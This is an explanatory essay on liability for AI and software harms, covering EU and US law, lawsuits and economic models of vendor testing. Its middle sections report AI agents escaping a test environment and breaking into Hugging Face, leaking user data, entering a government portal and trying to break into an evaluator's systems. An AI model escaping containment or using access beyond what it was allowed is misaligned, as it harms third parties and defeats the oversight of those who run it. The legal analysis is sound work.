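In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that the product rules don't cover. It would have made claims under national fault-based law easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, which left such claims to national tort law. In its work programme, the Commission cited "no foreseeable agreement"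 as the reason, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*.

Supporters of the proposed AI liability rules in the European Parliament blamed their withdrawal on industry pressure for simpler rules. Axel Voss, a German conservative, warned of a "Wild West", according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. His political group, however, backed the withdrawal in a committee opinion. In December 2025, Parliament's legal affairs committee declined to challenge the decision in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

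*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a debate on 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that AI companies should answer for harm as the charger's manufacturer would. Shortly before the debate, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act (the EU's main law regulating AI), said that fines under the Act punish companies without compensating victims.

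Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. She accused the other side of demanding more regulation while European developers fall behind American and Chinese ones, according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said the Commission had supported the proposal but met "a big reluctance" from national governments. He said the AI Act and the new product rules already cover some aspects of liability.

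The gap showed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the product rules because it is a company. Developers can also avoid liability under those rules by proving that they had neither placed a model on the EU market nor put it into service there, which will often be true during testing. The AI Act allows fines for violations, but Hugging Face would not receive the money. Kokalari's answer therefore doesn't address Benifei's point, although her separate worry about costs for European developers might still justify leaving the gap open.

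Reviving the old proposal would not introduce strict liability, however, because victims would still have to show fault, with some help with evidence and causation. A study that Parliament published in July 2025 found both the withdrawn proposal and the new product rules insufficient for high-risk AI and recommended a separate strict liability regime, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

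### What have vendors done to prepare?

There is little public evidence of how software companies have prepared, and nearly all the available material is advice to them. *Product liability extended*, from DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, tells firms to expect more lawsuits and to be ready to produce evidence. Reed Smith gives clients five priorities: mapping their exposure, preparing for disclosure, reviewing contracts, auditing their security and update practices, and checking their insurance. Only the audit has much to do with engineering, as one would expect from a law firm. A vendor could follow the list and be well prepared for a lawsuit without testing its next release any more thoroughly.

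Better evidence will take years. The Directive requires member states to publish final judgments from their higher courts, and by December 2030 the Commission must report on the law's costs and benefits and on whether companies can get insurance.

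## Could AI developers be strictly liable in the United States?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Directive. In March 2020, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and outside experts set up by Congress, proposed a narrower form of software liability. Companies that sell finished software or hardware would pay for the damage when attackers exploit a flaw that the company knew about and had not patched. The federal government has since adopted roughly 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not this one, according to The Record's *The struggle for software liability*.

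The Biden administration revived the idea in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, though it proposed liability for negligence rather than strict liability. It wanted Congress to pass a law that would stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract, and would hold vendors liable when they "fail to live up to the duty of care they owe".

No bill followed. Officials spent 2024 consulting lawyers, developers and trade groups, who did not agree on how secure a program has to be. Legal experts urged the White House to rely on private lawsuits, while officials leaned towards letting regulators set the standard. The officials expected to finish their consultations by the end of March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office.

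The industry had also fought the idea. BSA, a software trade group, told The Record that companies preoccupied with liability would have less time for more valuable work. Opponents also argued that customers can negotiate the protection they want, but even Delta, one of the world's largest airlines, signed a contract that caps CrowdStrike's liability. Chinmayi Sharma responded to the fear that liability would ruin software companies by saying that "we haven't seen cars just be litigated out of existence".

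The Trump administration has shown little interest in reviving the plan. In June 2025 the president cancelled a Biden order that would have required stricter attestations of secure development from the government's software suppliers. Some experts had wanted to base a safe harbour on such attestations. On AI, Trump has argued that companies are responsible for making their products safe, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) note in *Behind the Curtain*. In October 2026 the White House ordered the leading developers to disclose incidents involving rogue AI agents and to help the organisations affected. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, calls this the closest the administration had come to mandating anything from AI companies. The order did not give victims a right to compensation.

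### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known of these incidents became public on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident". Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had left an internal testing environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's production systems (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*).

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face contacted it. The agents took confidential data, but the data people first knew about was fairly benign, mainly the answers to a test of hacking ability.

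Other incidents emerged afterwards. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 ChatGPT users' images and got into a non-public Medicare portal of the Australian government, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. California alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that some of the agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three websites during tests, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). The victims lost privacy, staff time and money, but nobody appears to have suffered a physical injury.

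### Is developing frontier AI like blasting?

Supporters of strict liability mostly rely on the rule for abnormally dangerous activities, under which a victim needn't prove a defect or a careless act. In Noema magazine, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Porcaro (2026) applies the same argument to the OpenAI incident in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. Under Porcaro's version, a victim might collect the full loss from either the company that hosts a model or the customer that uses it. Judges and juries would also no longer have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires.

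The rule goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, which Britain's House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through into disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless, though his contractors may have been. He still had to pay, because a person who keeps something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" is responsible for the damage if it does. Deven Desai, a professor of business law, argues in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026) that a lawyer could use this rule against a company that builds AI software to stay in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then loses control of it.

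American courts have turned *Rylands* into a list of factors. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six: the degree of risk, the likely severity of the harm, whether reasonable care can remove the risk, whether the activity is common, whether it suits the place, and its value to the community. A judge rather than a jury weighs them. Porcaro thought it only a matter of time before someone argued in court that an AI company was strictly liable on this basis.

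AI companies have supplied much of the evidence on risk and severity. Kahn cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic expect a large incident, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Desai points to the many pages of risks in the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing. A defendant would reply that these are predictions, and that rogue agents have so far done less serious things, such as sending the Philadelphia police a false tip that was marked as spam. Klonick argues that self-serving hype about the break-in steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. A judge might also discount alarming forecasts from companies promoting a powerful product.

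The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. Courts have traditionally applied the rule to activities that threaten injury or property damage, as Porcaro concedes, but the agents at Hugging Face took data. Even if a plaintiff argued that similar models might shut down a hospital next time, the harm in the lawsuit must be the kind that makes the activity dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), vibrations from blasting frightened the mink on a nearby farm, and the mothers killed their young. Washington's highest court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is considered dangerous for its debris and shock waves, not because it frightens animals. A court could therefore accept that frontier models are abnormally dangerous because they might disable a power grid, and still deny strict liability for stolen data.

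The factor about reasonable care is awkward for plaintiffs who allege carelessness, because strict liability is meant for danger that remains after everyone has been careful. Porcaro argues that guardrails on advanced models are bound to be imperfect. The incidents are also not confined to one company. The UK's AI Security Institute has reported that a model under test tried to break into the institute's own evaluation systems. California, however, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

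If California is right, ordinary care would have prevented the attack, and a negligence claim should be enough. A federal appeals court used this reasoning to reject strict liability in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner saw no reason to think that careful maintenance could not have prevented the leak. Proving that OpenAI was careless would therefore weaken a plaintiff's argument that its testing is abnormally dangerous.

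Strict liability also excludes activities in common usage, which is why courts judge most car accidents under negligence. Desai thinks lawyers could make a strong case that rogue AI is not in common usage, because most people have no access to it. That argument works well for the July tests, since only a few companies train and test such models, but it is weaker once a model is released. The Restatement (Third) treats electricity distribution as common even if one company does all of it, because the wires reach nearly every home, and much the same is true of chatbots. A developer might therefore be strictly liable for what a model does during a test before release, but not for what it does for a customer a month later, unless the customer can prove a defect.

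The other two factors, the activity's location and its value, probably matter less. A test on machines with no route to the internet is more appropriate to its location than a test that could reach other people's servers, much as blasting is more acceptable in a desert than in a city. On value, developers would point to AI's uses in medicine and science. The Restatement (Third) drops both factors.

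On the facts known so far, a judge would probably refuse to apply strict liability to the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody suffered physical harm and the evidence of carelessness looks strong. An agent that cut the power to a hospital despite good containment would be a much better case for strict liability. Since tort law is mostly state law, a state legislature could also settle the matter by declaring the testing of certain models abnormally dangerous. Porcaro sees this as an easy approach for states to follow.

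### Punitive damages for near misses

Strict liability alone would cost OpenAI little here, because a defendant normally pays only for harm it has caused. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) names two gaps in current law. Victims have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which punish and deter by making the defendant pay more than compensation.

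Weil supports punitive damages because some AI disasters would be uninsurable. If a model caused $1 trillion in damage, no company or insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make a developer careful enough. Weil would make the developer pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

Suppose a type of test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $100 million per test. Suppose the test also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that does $5 million of damage. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer expects to pay $50,000 per test for near misses, and it can't pay for the disaster. To make the developer bear the full $100 million, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to each near miss. The developer would then have reason to spend up to about $100 million making the test safe, or not to run it.

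The calculation depends on a probability that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster were one in a million, the punitive award would fall from $10 billion to $100 million, and expert witnesses could easily disagree by that much. A court would also need to know whether the near miss and the disaster have the same cause, since precautions against one might do nothing about the other.

The $10 billion award also raises constitutional problems. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and this one is 2,000 times the compensation. The court added in 2007 that a jury may not punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, let alone for harm that never happened. Most states also require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. A legislature might get closer to Weil's result with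 a civil penalty payable to the state, although the Constitution also limits fines.

The Hugging Face break-in resembles the near miss that Weil had in mind. The direct loss seems modest, but the incident showed that OpenAI could lose control of hundreds of agents and not notice for days. Ordinary compensation would be based on the direct loss and would not account for that risk.

### What could Hugging Face recover?

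Suppose Hugging Face spent $3 million on investigating the attack, rebuilding its systems and informing its users, and sued OpenAI for that amount.

Courts hearing negligence claims often treat violating a safety statute or ignoring industry standards and best practices as powerful evidence of carelessness, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The non-profit alleges that OpenAI disabled cyber guardrails for its agents and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. It also alleges that the company took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, shortly before the break-in.

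OpenAI could say that nothing like this had happened before. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, disagrees in an article titled *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026). Ryan Calo, a law professor, told AFP that the lack of precedent might help OpenAI but would not help the next company. As incidents accumulate, negligence becomes easier to prove, so strict liability adds less for victims of similar accidents.

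Even with good proof of carelessness, Hugging Face might not recover the $3 million, because it is a financial loss. The California Supreme Court held in 2019, after a gas leak near Los Angeles, that local businesses could not recover lost income in negligence if the leak had not damaged their property or injured anyone. Hugging Face has a better argument than those businesses because the agents entered its own systems, but a court might not regard altered data as damaged property.

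A product liability claim would probably fail earlier. The rule covers products that a business has sold or distributed, and OpenAI was running these models in its own tests. Product liability doesn't apply to accidents before release, which is an important limit on its use to improve AI testing. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would cover such an accident, and OpenAI would owe the $3 million even if its containment had been excellent. But Hugging Face would first have to get past the physical harm requirement.

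Computer crime laws avoid that obstacle. California's law lets the owner of a computer system sue for the cost of an intrusion, but only if the defendant acted "knowingly". Weil points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken in, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently. AB 316 stops OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Strict liability wouldn't require Hugging Face to prove knowledge, but that rule was made for physical harm, and Hugging Face's loss is financial.

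Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### The lawsuits over the break-in

Hugging Face has not brought any of these claims. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, and asked policymakers to consider a legal framework for this kind of risk.

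LASST sued instead, on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law. To show that it was injured, LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public. That is a thin basis for a suit over access to servers it doesn't own. LASST also alleges that OpenAI's staff either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. It seeks an injunction against further unauthorised access rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

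California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its testing. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab faces.

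California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The state may count violations in a way that makes the total far larger, but the injunction is the greater threat to how OpenAI tests its models. Neither suit, as reported, includes a request for a court to declare frontier AI testing abnormally dangerous.

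### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the dispute over whether AI systems are products by classifying them as products. It would let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. It would also restrict the contract terms that developers use to avoid liability. Because it builds on product liability, it suits a released chatbot much better than a model that escapes during a test. Congress had not enacted it when the Hugging Face incident occurred.

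The SAFE AI Act is closer to the facts of that incident. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Because the liability would cover unintended actions, injured third parties would not have to prove what OpenAI knew. The bill was still a discussion draft in early December, with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

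At the end of September 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability would need new law. Calo told AFP that a prosecution over the break-in would probably fail today, because it would require the company to have been at least reckless.

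Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has accepted the general idea of liability since at least May 2023. At a Senate hearing that month, Hawley proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue OpenAI, and that clearer laws about the technology would definitely be a good thing. This falls well short of endorsing strict liability, because the existing claims he had in mind mostly depend on fault or a defect.

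### Can liability replace regulation?

Another reason for Hawley's 2023 proposal was that he thought a new AI agency would end up under the control of the companies it was supposed to regulate. He asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, replied that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that existing laws leave gaps.

The argument returned in September 2026, when the investor Joe Lonsdale said in an interview that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause, and used this as an argument against regulating them. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, shared the interview approvingly. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees with them about liability but not about regulation, and notes that aviation has both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official,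 added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, inspections and incident reporting alongside liability. According to Marcus, Hawley also supported both liability and regulation by then.

Sacks and Lonsdale reasonably argue that a developer knows its own systems better than an agency does. Strict liability lets the developer choose the cheapest way to prevent harm. Marcus goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation. Under a strict rule, a court doesn't need an official standard of care, which is one of Porcaro's main reasons for wanting such a rule.

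But liability works only if victims find out who harmed them. OpenAI did not know for days that its agents were inside Hugging Face, and Anthropic did not tell the governments involved about some of its agents' actions until months later. An organisation can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about, so a duty to monitor agents and report incidents would make liability more effective. Regulation also helps victims in negligence cases, because it is easier to prove that a company was careless if it broke a safety rule.

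A system that relies on lawsuits also gives AI companies a reason to be less candid. VandeHei and Allen expect general counsels to push the companies to tone down their warnings, because the most honest companies create the most evidence that they foresaw the danger. Strict liability would weaken this incentive somewhat, since a victim could get compensation without proving what the company knew, but it would not remove the incentive, because punitive damages still depend on knowledge. A mandatory reporting rule would limit what a company's lawyers could withhold.

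Some critics reject a large role for tort law. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, warns that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to "a dramatic halt" and says the industry usually shares risk through contracts. But contracts do little for a company like Hugging Face, which was an outsider to the tests and had no chance to negotiate over them before it was attacked.

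The lawsuits so far also make the distinction Sacks and Lonsdale draw less clear. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. If LASST or California wins an injunction, a judge in San Francisco, without the technical staff a regulator would have, will have to decide what OpenAI may do in its tests.

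## What does economic theory predict vendors would do?

Unlike an injunction, damages let the company decide how to test. It has to weigh the cost of testing against what a failure would cost it in court. Economists have modelled this choice since the early 1970s.

### The basic model

A vendor spends an amount x on testing. The chance that its program fails is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. A failure costs the vendor L. The vendor chooses x to minimise

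x + p(x)L

so it keeps adding tests until the last dollar reduces the expected payout, p(x)L, by exactly one dollar. If L is the whole loss that users suffer, the vendor's costs are the same as society's, and the cheapest amount of testing for the vendor is also the best amount overall.

Suppose a failure would cost users $50 million and the vendor can choose among three levels of testing. The table shows the vendor's expected cost, in millions of dollars, in four situations.

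| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of failure | Pays the whole loss | Pays 10% of the loss | Has only $10 million to lose | Negligence, with basic testing as the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20% | 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Basic | 2 | 8% | 6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Thorough | 6 | 3% | 7.5 | 6.15 | 6.3 | 6 |

Basic testing is best for society, with a total cost of $6 million. Thorough testing prevents more failures, but it costs $4 million more and reduces the expected loss by only $2.5 million. A strictly liable vendor that can pay the whole loss therefore chooses basic testing.

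Under negligence, the vendor also chooses basic testing, but for a different reason. If courts treat basic testing as reasonable care, a vendor that does it owes nothing for failures and spends only $2 million. With less testing it would face an expected $10 million in damages, and more testing would cost it $6 million without reducing its liability. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) credits a 1973 paper by Brown with first proving that both rules lead to the right level of care. However, the vendor bears the remaining 8% risk under strict liability, while users bear it under negligence.

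In these models, a strictly liable vendor pays for every failure it causes, much as it would under clause 2 of the Kamp–Geer proposal. American product liability law also requires that the product be defective. In states where the victim has to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, vendors would often behave more like the vendor in the negligence column.

### Where the two rules diverge

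Brown's result depends on courts knowing a great deal. Shavell points out that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine the best level of care and what the defendant did. A court can't include a precaution in the standard if it can't observe it. His example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror.

Software testing includes many such precautions. Suppose $500,000 of the $2 million for basic testing pays engineers to investigate odd results that don't clearly count as failures. Skipping this work raises the chance of failure from 8% to 12% and adds $2 million to users' expected losses. A court can see from the records that the vendor ran all the usual tests, but not how carefully the engineers considered the results. Under negligence, the vendor would therefore skip the work and save $500,000, whereas under strict liability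 it would keep paying the engineers because it would otherwise bear the extra $2 million in expected losses itself.

The two rules also lead to different choices when testing gets cheaper. Suppose new AI tools cut the cost of thorough testing from $6 million to $3 million. The total cost of thorough testing falls to $4.5 million, making it better than basic testing. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* makes the general point that a firm should make a product safer when safety becomes cheaper to provide. A strictly liable vendor would switch to thorough testing without waiting for a court. A vendor under negligence would stay with basic testing for as long as courts accepted it, because thorough testing would cost it another $1 million and save it nothing.

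How long that lasts depends on the courts, which don't have to accept the industry's usual practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, although few tugs carried them. But a court can raise the standard only when someone sues over a failure and finds an expert who can explain the new tools.

Strict liability also affects how widely a vendor releases its product. Shavell (1980), *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses driving as its standard example. Under negligence, a careful driver isn't liable for accidents and will go for a drive on a whim, because the remaining risk falls on pedestrians. Suppose the vendor could also sell its program in another industry, where the market is worth $5 million and the testing costs, risks and losses are the same. Under negligence, it would spend $2 million on basic testing and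 gain $3 million. Under strict liability, it would also expect to pay $4 million in damages, so it would stay out to avoid losing $1 million. Staying out is better for society if the $5 million includes everything the new customers gain.

In the model, a vendor under negligence expands until the benefit of one more release equals x, the cost of testing it. Under strict liability, it stops when the benefit equals x + p(x)L, the cost of testing plus the expected harm. Courts could in principle find a vendor negligent for entering a market at all, but they rarely do because they would have to judge the value of the whole business. A court can more easily judge whether a developer tested its chatbot properly than whether it should have offered the chatbot to hospitals.

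The same reasoning led Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, to criticise courts for usually refusing to apply strict liability, the rule for blasting, to activities in common use. This refusal is one of the obstacles that AI plaintiffs face. A danger doesn't become smaller because many people create it, and a widely used product can do more total harm than a rare one. On this view, a developer shouldn't escape strict liability just because its model has a billion users, though the model would still have to be dangerous enough for the rule to apply.

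### Customers who know the risk

When the potential victims are a vendor's customers, they can protect themselves by refusing to buy, and Shavell shows that the need for liability then depends on what they know about the risk. He uses the example of food poisoning at restaurants. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, a dirty one loses business and no liability is necessary. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so none does. If they misjudge even the average, they also eat out too often or too rarely, and only strict liability corrects this, because the price of a meal then includes the expected cost of illness.

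In the software example, basic testing reduces users' expected losses from $10 million to $4 million. Customers who knew this would pay up to $6 million more for the tested program, so the vendor would spend $2 million on testing even without the threat of a lawsuit. Customers who can't tell the two programs apart won't pay more for the tested one, which is the lemons problem again.

Vendors may spend too little on safety even when customers are well informed. In *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, Hua and Spier (2020) say that the case for product liability "is not as strong as it first appears", because well-informed customers would pay more for safer products. But their model includes an exception. Suppose a program's heaviest users have the most accidents but also benefit most overall. The vendor sets its price to attract light users, because they are the ones deciding whether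 to buy the program at all. Light users have few accidents and won't pay much for safety, so the vendor disclaims liability and spends too little on safety. In this case the model supports limits on disclaimers. The same conditions could easily hold for business software, where an airline gains far more from a program than a small office does and loses far more when the program crashes.

Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, reaches a more surprising result about a monopolist that sells to the whole market. Security, q, runs from 0 to 1. The expected loss from attacks is a(1 − q), and the cost of security is tVq², where V is the program's value and t reflects how hard it is to secure. Write m for how much the least interested customer cares about the program and r for the loss that customers expect, which may be less than a. Without liability, the vendor chooses

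q = rm / 2tV

and with liability it chooses

q = a / 2tV.

If customers judge the risk correctly, r equals a. Kim assumes that m is greater than 1, so liability then reduces security, because customers whom it fully protects no longer pay extra for a secure program. With m at 2, liability cuts security in half if customers judge the risk correctly, but improves it if they recognise less than half of the risk.

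The first result depends on a questionable assumption. In Kim's model, customers suffer different losses, but the vendor's liability cost is the same for each of them, a(1 − q). If the vendor had to pay each customer's actual loss, the formula would give slightly more security with liability than without it, even when customers are well informed. The second result is more robust and probably more relevant, since even Schneier couldn't tell a secure USB stick from an insecure one.

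Kim also argues that a monopolist would not offer to share the risk if its customers judge it correctly, but might if they can't estimate their losses and think the risk is high. A new competitor with an equally good product might offer this to avoid competing only on price.

### Vendors that cannot pay

In the example, a vendor that pays only 10% of users' losses does no testing, because testing would cost $2 million and save it only $600,000 in expected damages. A liability cap can have this effect. The cap in CrowdStrike's contract with Delta would reduce CrowdStrike's share of Delta's losses to under 2%, although a vendor also loses money in other ways when its product fails.

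Strict liability with no cap would produce the same result if the vendor had only $10 million to lose. It would go bankrupt whether the damages were $10 million or $50 million, so it would ignore any damages above $10 million. Basic testing in the example reduces the chance of failure by 12 percentage points, so spending $2 million on it is worthwhile only for a vendor with more than about $16.7 million at stake. Economists call a company that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. Even a very large company can be judgment-proof if the possible harm is large enough, which is why Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses.

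Negligence works better than strict liability for a small vendor, provided that courts can see what the vendor did. Under strict liability, a vendor with $12 million in assets expects to pay $2.4 million if it does no testing and $2.96 million, including the cost of testing, if it does basic testing, so it does none. Under negligence, basic testing costs $2 million and removes its liability, so it tests. Strict liability is meant to be tougher on vendors, but it can therefore make a small company less careful. Requiring such a company to carry insurance might help, if the insurer checks how it tests.

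Vendors also pay less than the full loss if victims don't sue, as often happens when a bug costs many customers a small amount each. Shavell gives an extreme example where spending $1 on care would cut the chance of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%. A lawsuit costs the victim $200, so nobody sues and the injurer takes no care, although the threat of a suit would have prevented nearly all the harm. Strict liability would do little about small losses like these unless users could also bring class actions, which many licences forbid.

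### Users who don't install patches

Users can often prevent software failures too, but they have less reason to try if they expect full compensation. A firm might stop making backups, for example, if the vendor had to pay for any lost files. Shavell shows that a defence of contributory negligence, which frees the vendor from paying if the user was careless, in theory leads both sides to take proper care. No liability rule can also lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each to bear the whole loss.

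Beard, Ford and colleagues (2010) use this reasoning in *Tort Liability for Software Developers* to separate two kinds of software. "Intrinsic" software is built into a product such as a car's brakes, and the user may not know it exists. They think strict liability may suit it, because only the maker can reduce the risk. "Extrinsic" software is a program that customers choose, install and maintain, and strict liability would weaken their reasons to do this carefully. The infusion pump's software is clearly intrinsic, and an accounting program on the firm's own computer is clearly extrinsic. But the concern about customers' care is mainly a reason to take their carelessness into account, as the EU's Directive does when someone ignores a safety update. It doesn't show that the vendor of an accounting program should be liable only for negligence.

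Patching raises a harder problem, because an unpatched computer can infect others. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security*, model a vendor whose customers decide whether to buy its program and whether to install its patches. Testing and installing a patch costs money, so many customers don't do it, and each unpatched machine adds to the risk for the others. Some attacks, called "zero-day" attacks, exploit a flaw before the vendor has released a patch.

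August and Tunca compare three policies. Under loss liability, the vendor compensates users for some or all of their losses from zero-day attacks. Under patch liability, it pays some or all of their patching costs. The third policy is a government standard for how much the vendor must invest in security.

Loss liability performs poorly. It doesn't improve welfare when the vendor can no longer change the program's security. When the vendor can still invest in security, loss liability can increase both investment and welfare, but only if zero-day attacks are rare enough. Under those conditions, a government standard can work better than either loss liability or making the vendor share patching costs. If zero-day attacks are common and patching isn't too expensive, the best policy is to make the vendor pay part of the patching costs. August's summary, *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability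 Policies*, suggests the vendor could do this by offering a discount to customers who agree to patch.

The result is poor mainly because of pricing. August reports that a liable vendor sometimes invests more in security, but also tends to raise its price to limit the number of users and therefore the losses it has to cover. In Shavell's competitive market, a higher price helps because it makes buyers take the risk into account. A monopolist already charges too much, and liability raises its price further. So the finding applies better to a dominant operating system than to payroll software, where a vendor that raised its price too far would lose customers to its rivals.

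Kim, Chen and Mukhopadhyay also model a monopolist in *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* (2011), comparing liability with patching. In their model, liability's effect depends heavily on how losses differ between customers. Releasing patches can improve security and welfare however losses are distributed, as long as patches are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop.

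In two other models, liability alone also fails to produce the best outcome. In *Security Patch Management*, the vendor releases patches on one schedule and a customer installs them on another. Sharing the cost of patching can align the two schedules, but liability alone can't. In *Attack-Deterring and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity*, Lam (2015) finds that a fully liable vendor spends too little on deterring attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Combining a minimum standard with partial liability can correct both problems.

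All these models concern attacks, and most assume that customers choose when to patch. Many vendors now install updates themselves, as Delta alleges CrowdStrike did, which takes that choice away from the customer. CrowdStrike's faulty update harmed the customers who received it promptly, so reducing their compensation for carelessness would make no sense. For failures like this, the basic model is a better guide than the patching models.

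Ben-Shahar (2005) argues that liability law discourages manufacturers from learning more about the risks of products they have already sold. A vendor that finds a dangerous bug may have to warn customers or recall the product, and its test report becomes evidence against it. A purely strict rule would weaken this disincentive, because the vendor would pay for the harm whether or not it had known about the bug. The disincentive remains wherever the law imposes liability or increases damages because the vendor knew.

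### When to release a product

The models so far mostly leave out when a vendor launches its product. *Smart Products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2022) studies this decision for the only company developing self-driving cars in a market where ordinary cars are already on sale. The company spends money each year to make its cars safer, decides when to launch them, and sets the price. Under strict liability, it pays a fixed share of the damage from every accident its cars cause. According to the 2020 preprint, the model uses American data, including 7.4 insurance claims a year per 100 cars and average damage of about $39,200 per vehicle.

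A larger share of liability makes self-driving cars safer in the long run, but less safe in the early years than they would be under a milder rule. Higher liability costs raise the price and reduce sales, so the company earns less from each safety improvement and makes improvements more slowly. It also launches later, and more people are still driving ordinary cars in those early years. If development is expensive enough, a large share can stop the company from starting at all.

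With the American data, these early costs outweigh the long-term gain. Dawid and Muehlheusser conclude that manufacturers should not have to pay more under this kind of rule than they already do for conventional cars. A well-designed negligence rule does better, because a company that meets the safety standard owes nothing and has less reason to delay. Requiring the company to meet a minimum safety standard before launch has almost the same effect.

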